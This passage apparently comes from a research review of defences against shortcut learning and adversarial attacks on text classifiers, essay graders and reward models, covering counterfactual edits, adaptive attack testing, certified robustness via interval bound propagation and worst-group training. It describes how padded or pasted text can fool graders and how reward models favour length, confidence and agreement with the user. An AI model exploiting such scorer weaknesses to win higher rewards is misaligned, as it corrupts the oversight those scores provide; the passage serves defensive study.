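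The natural remedy is to vary the edits more. When Joshi and He added more types of edit but kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews without requiring the changes to be minimal. Classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on the crowdworkers' edits in most tests on unfamiliar data.

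The linear argument applies less directly to reward models, because a feature that is the same in both answers cancels out of their loss. CROME's edited pairs therefore shouldn't reduce the weight that a linear reward model gives to a quality Gemini failed to list, but they don't increase it either.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A defence that teaches a scorer to ignore a kind of change can fail when a change of that kind affects the quality of the text. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies two opposite errors in image classifiers. A model is too sensitive if a meaningless change alters its output, and too invariant if a meaningful change doesn't. Automated essay scorers have the same two faults, called oversensitivity and overstability.

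Many defences define a harmless change by its size, such as the number of words replaced, but in grading a small change can make an answer wrong while a larger one leaves it correct. Swapping the two animals in "Pandas eat bamboo and koalas eat eucalyptus" changes only two words and makes the answer wrong, while a harmless rewording may change six. No limit on the number of changed words avoids both possible errors, because a grader that tolerates only one changed word can still mark down the rewording, and a grader that gives the same score to every version with up to six changed words has to accept the swapped answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure of size that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

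The researchers demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. One published model was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate on the test set, even if an attacker changed the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and in 88% of cases most people then read a different digit. The proof was correct, because the model kept its original answers, but the right answers had changed, so the model agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images. In all their comparisons, the defended models agreed with people less often on such images than an undefended model did.

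Word meanings raise the same difficulty. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered making a model treat each word and its close neighbours in meaning as identical. Because each neighbour has other neighbours, this would have put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Training against a shortcut can also reverse it, as has happened in recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones. The wrong answer and one correct answer each averaged under 190 words, and the other correct answer was a wordier version of about 480. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected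 training data to discourage wordiness, chose it less often when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

A narrower definition of the harmless change can reduce this drawback. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a reward model's internal representations of wordy and concise versions of correct answers, then removed the direction of that average difference from the representations. Both versions are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness. The gap between the scores of wordy and concise answers shrank, and accuracy did not fall. The same approach worked for hedging and answer position, but not for agreement with the user, which is harder to separate from content.

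Developers can also add pairs that should receive different scores, as CROME does. In the digit experiments, training on rotated and shifted images made the defended models agree with people more often, but those trained to tolerate large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers can easily miss these failures if they test a defence only on the changes it was trained on. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out the usual principle for a stricter test. The attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is bound only by limits the researchers stated in advance. If the developers change the defence in response, they need to test it again with an attack designed for the new version.

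The same work recommends counting a defence as beaten on an example if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose two attacks on an essay marker each succeed on 50% of essays, but on different halves. Each attack reported separately has a 50% success rate, yet a cheat who can try both succeeds on every essay.

Designers can try to test a defence against adaptive attackers and still miss attacks that break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers had tried to run such tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that a person has to adapt the attack to each defence.

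*Reward Bias Substitution* states a theorem that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected it, even when the true quality of every answer is known. Two corrected reward models can agree on all those answers and still differ on the answers that a language model will write after training on their scores. The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend starting from at least two language models, using each reward model to train them or to select their best answers, and measuring changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness.

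Combined with the weaknesses in the earlier experiments, these recommendations suggest that researchers should:

- state what the attacker knows, may change and can afford, including the number of attempts;
- search for new attacks on the finished model and include kinds of attack that were absent from training;
- ask people whether the altered texts still deserve the lower score;
- check features that the defence did not target, and texts in which the targeted feature is a real sign of quality.

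Such a test takes a lot of work and is hard to repeat exactly, so fixed attacks remain useful for comparing defences.

### Guarantees for every change in a set

Some defences come with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, including attacks that nobody has tried. Jia and colleagues gave such a guarantee against attacks that substitute words, for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each word had up to eight permitted substitutes, and the median review had 10³¹ possible versions, too many to check individually.

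Their method, interval bound propagation, follows ranges of numbers through the network instead of individual texts. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value that any permitted substitute could give to each number in the word's representation. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each layer. Suppose a layer computes 2 × A − B, where A can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 and B anything from 0 to 0.2. Its output must lie between 0 and 1. If the range at the end of the network lies entirely on the "positive" side, no combination of substitutes can make the model call the review negative. Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss within the range:

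(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit of the loss

The table gives accuracy in per cent for one type of network. The attack searched for harmful combinations of substitutes, and data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each review.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | 75.0 | 74.2 |

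The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The result is still strong evidence that changing the loss can protect against attacks that were not in the training data, as long as they belong to the specified set.

The guarantee covers word substitutions but not insertions or deletions, so it doesn't apply to a pasted sentence or a padded essay. A model can also meet the guarantee while relying on a severe shortcut. A grader that only counts words would meet it perfectly, because replacing one word with another doesn't change the count.

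Later work has extended such guarantees to larger models and other kinds of changes. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, certified BERT by combining its outputs over random substitutions, much as CertDR later did for search rankers. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers inserting, deleting and replacing characters, up to a fixed number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025) covers large language models, but only for word substitutions. A pasted paragraph amounts to hundreds of character insertions. A guarantee wide enough to cover it would also cover edits that change the meaning completely, which is the same problem as with the panda answer.

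### Better pretrained models

A more capable model may need less protection, because it can learn more from the few training examples that break a shortcut. In Joshi and He's experiments, BERT scored 59.7% on MNLI and RoBERTa scored 73.8% after training on the same small set of ordinary pairs. Most of the defences in their study produced smaller gains than this. Edited pairs left BERT's score about the same, at 60.2%, and lowered RoBERTa's to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa could already learn from ordinary data most of what the edited pairs would add.

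The evidence from reward models is less encouraging. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. They also found two new problems, a preference for the writing style of particular language models and a sensitivity to the order of answers. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Larger Skywork models were not reliably better at resisting deliberate attacks. Better pretraining probably helps most when the labels are sound and the only problem is that exceptions are rare. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, a better model can learn that preference more accurately.

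### Training on the worst-scoring group

Worst-group training divides the data into groups and focuses on reducing the loss of the group where it is highest, instead of the average loss. The best-known version is GroupDRO. The 100 essays would form four groups by length and grade. A model that relied on length would have a very high loss on long bad essays and short good ones, so training would reduce that reliance.

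Results on text are fairly good. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares GroupDRO with ordinary training on MNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with GroupDRO and 66.8% without it, and average accuracy was about the same. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 70.6% with GroupDRO and 63.7% without it, but average accuracy was 3.6 points lower with GroupDRO.

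However, the groups have to be based on the right shortcut. "Rare words mean good" is right for 80% of the essays in each of the four groups, so dividing the essays by length doesn't reveal it. Dividing them by rare words as well gives eight groups, but one contains only a single long, bad essay with rare words, and another only a single short, good essay without them. A model could memorise both essays, and each further yes-or-no feature would double the number of groups.

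Someone also has to label the groups, which *FairDropout* (2025) describes as prohibitively expensive for large datasets. Some newer methods need group labels only for a small validation set, or retrain only the last layer. But *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that methods that give small groups more weight work poorly when there are several shortcuts at once, because the groups become too small to represent the variety within them.

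Tests on images suggest that even with correctly chosen groups, there is a trade-off between accuracy on examples that fit the shortcut and accuracy on examples that break it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), GroupDRO usually improved results more than retraining only the last layer, but it took longer. On one artificial dataset, the original model misclassified nearly all the examples that broke the shortcut. GroupDRO corrected about half of them but made the model less accurate on the rest of the data.
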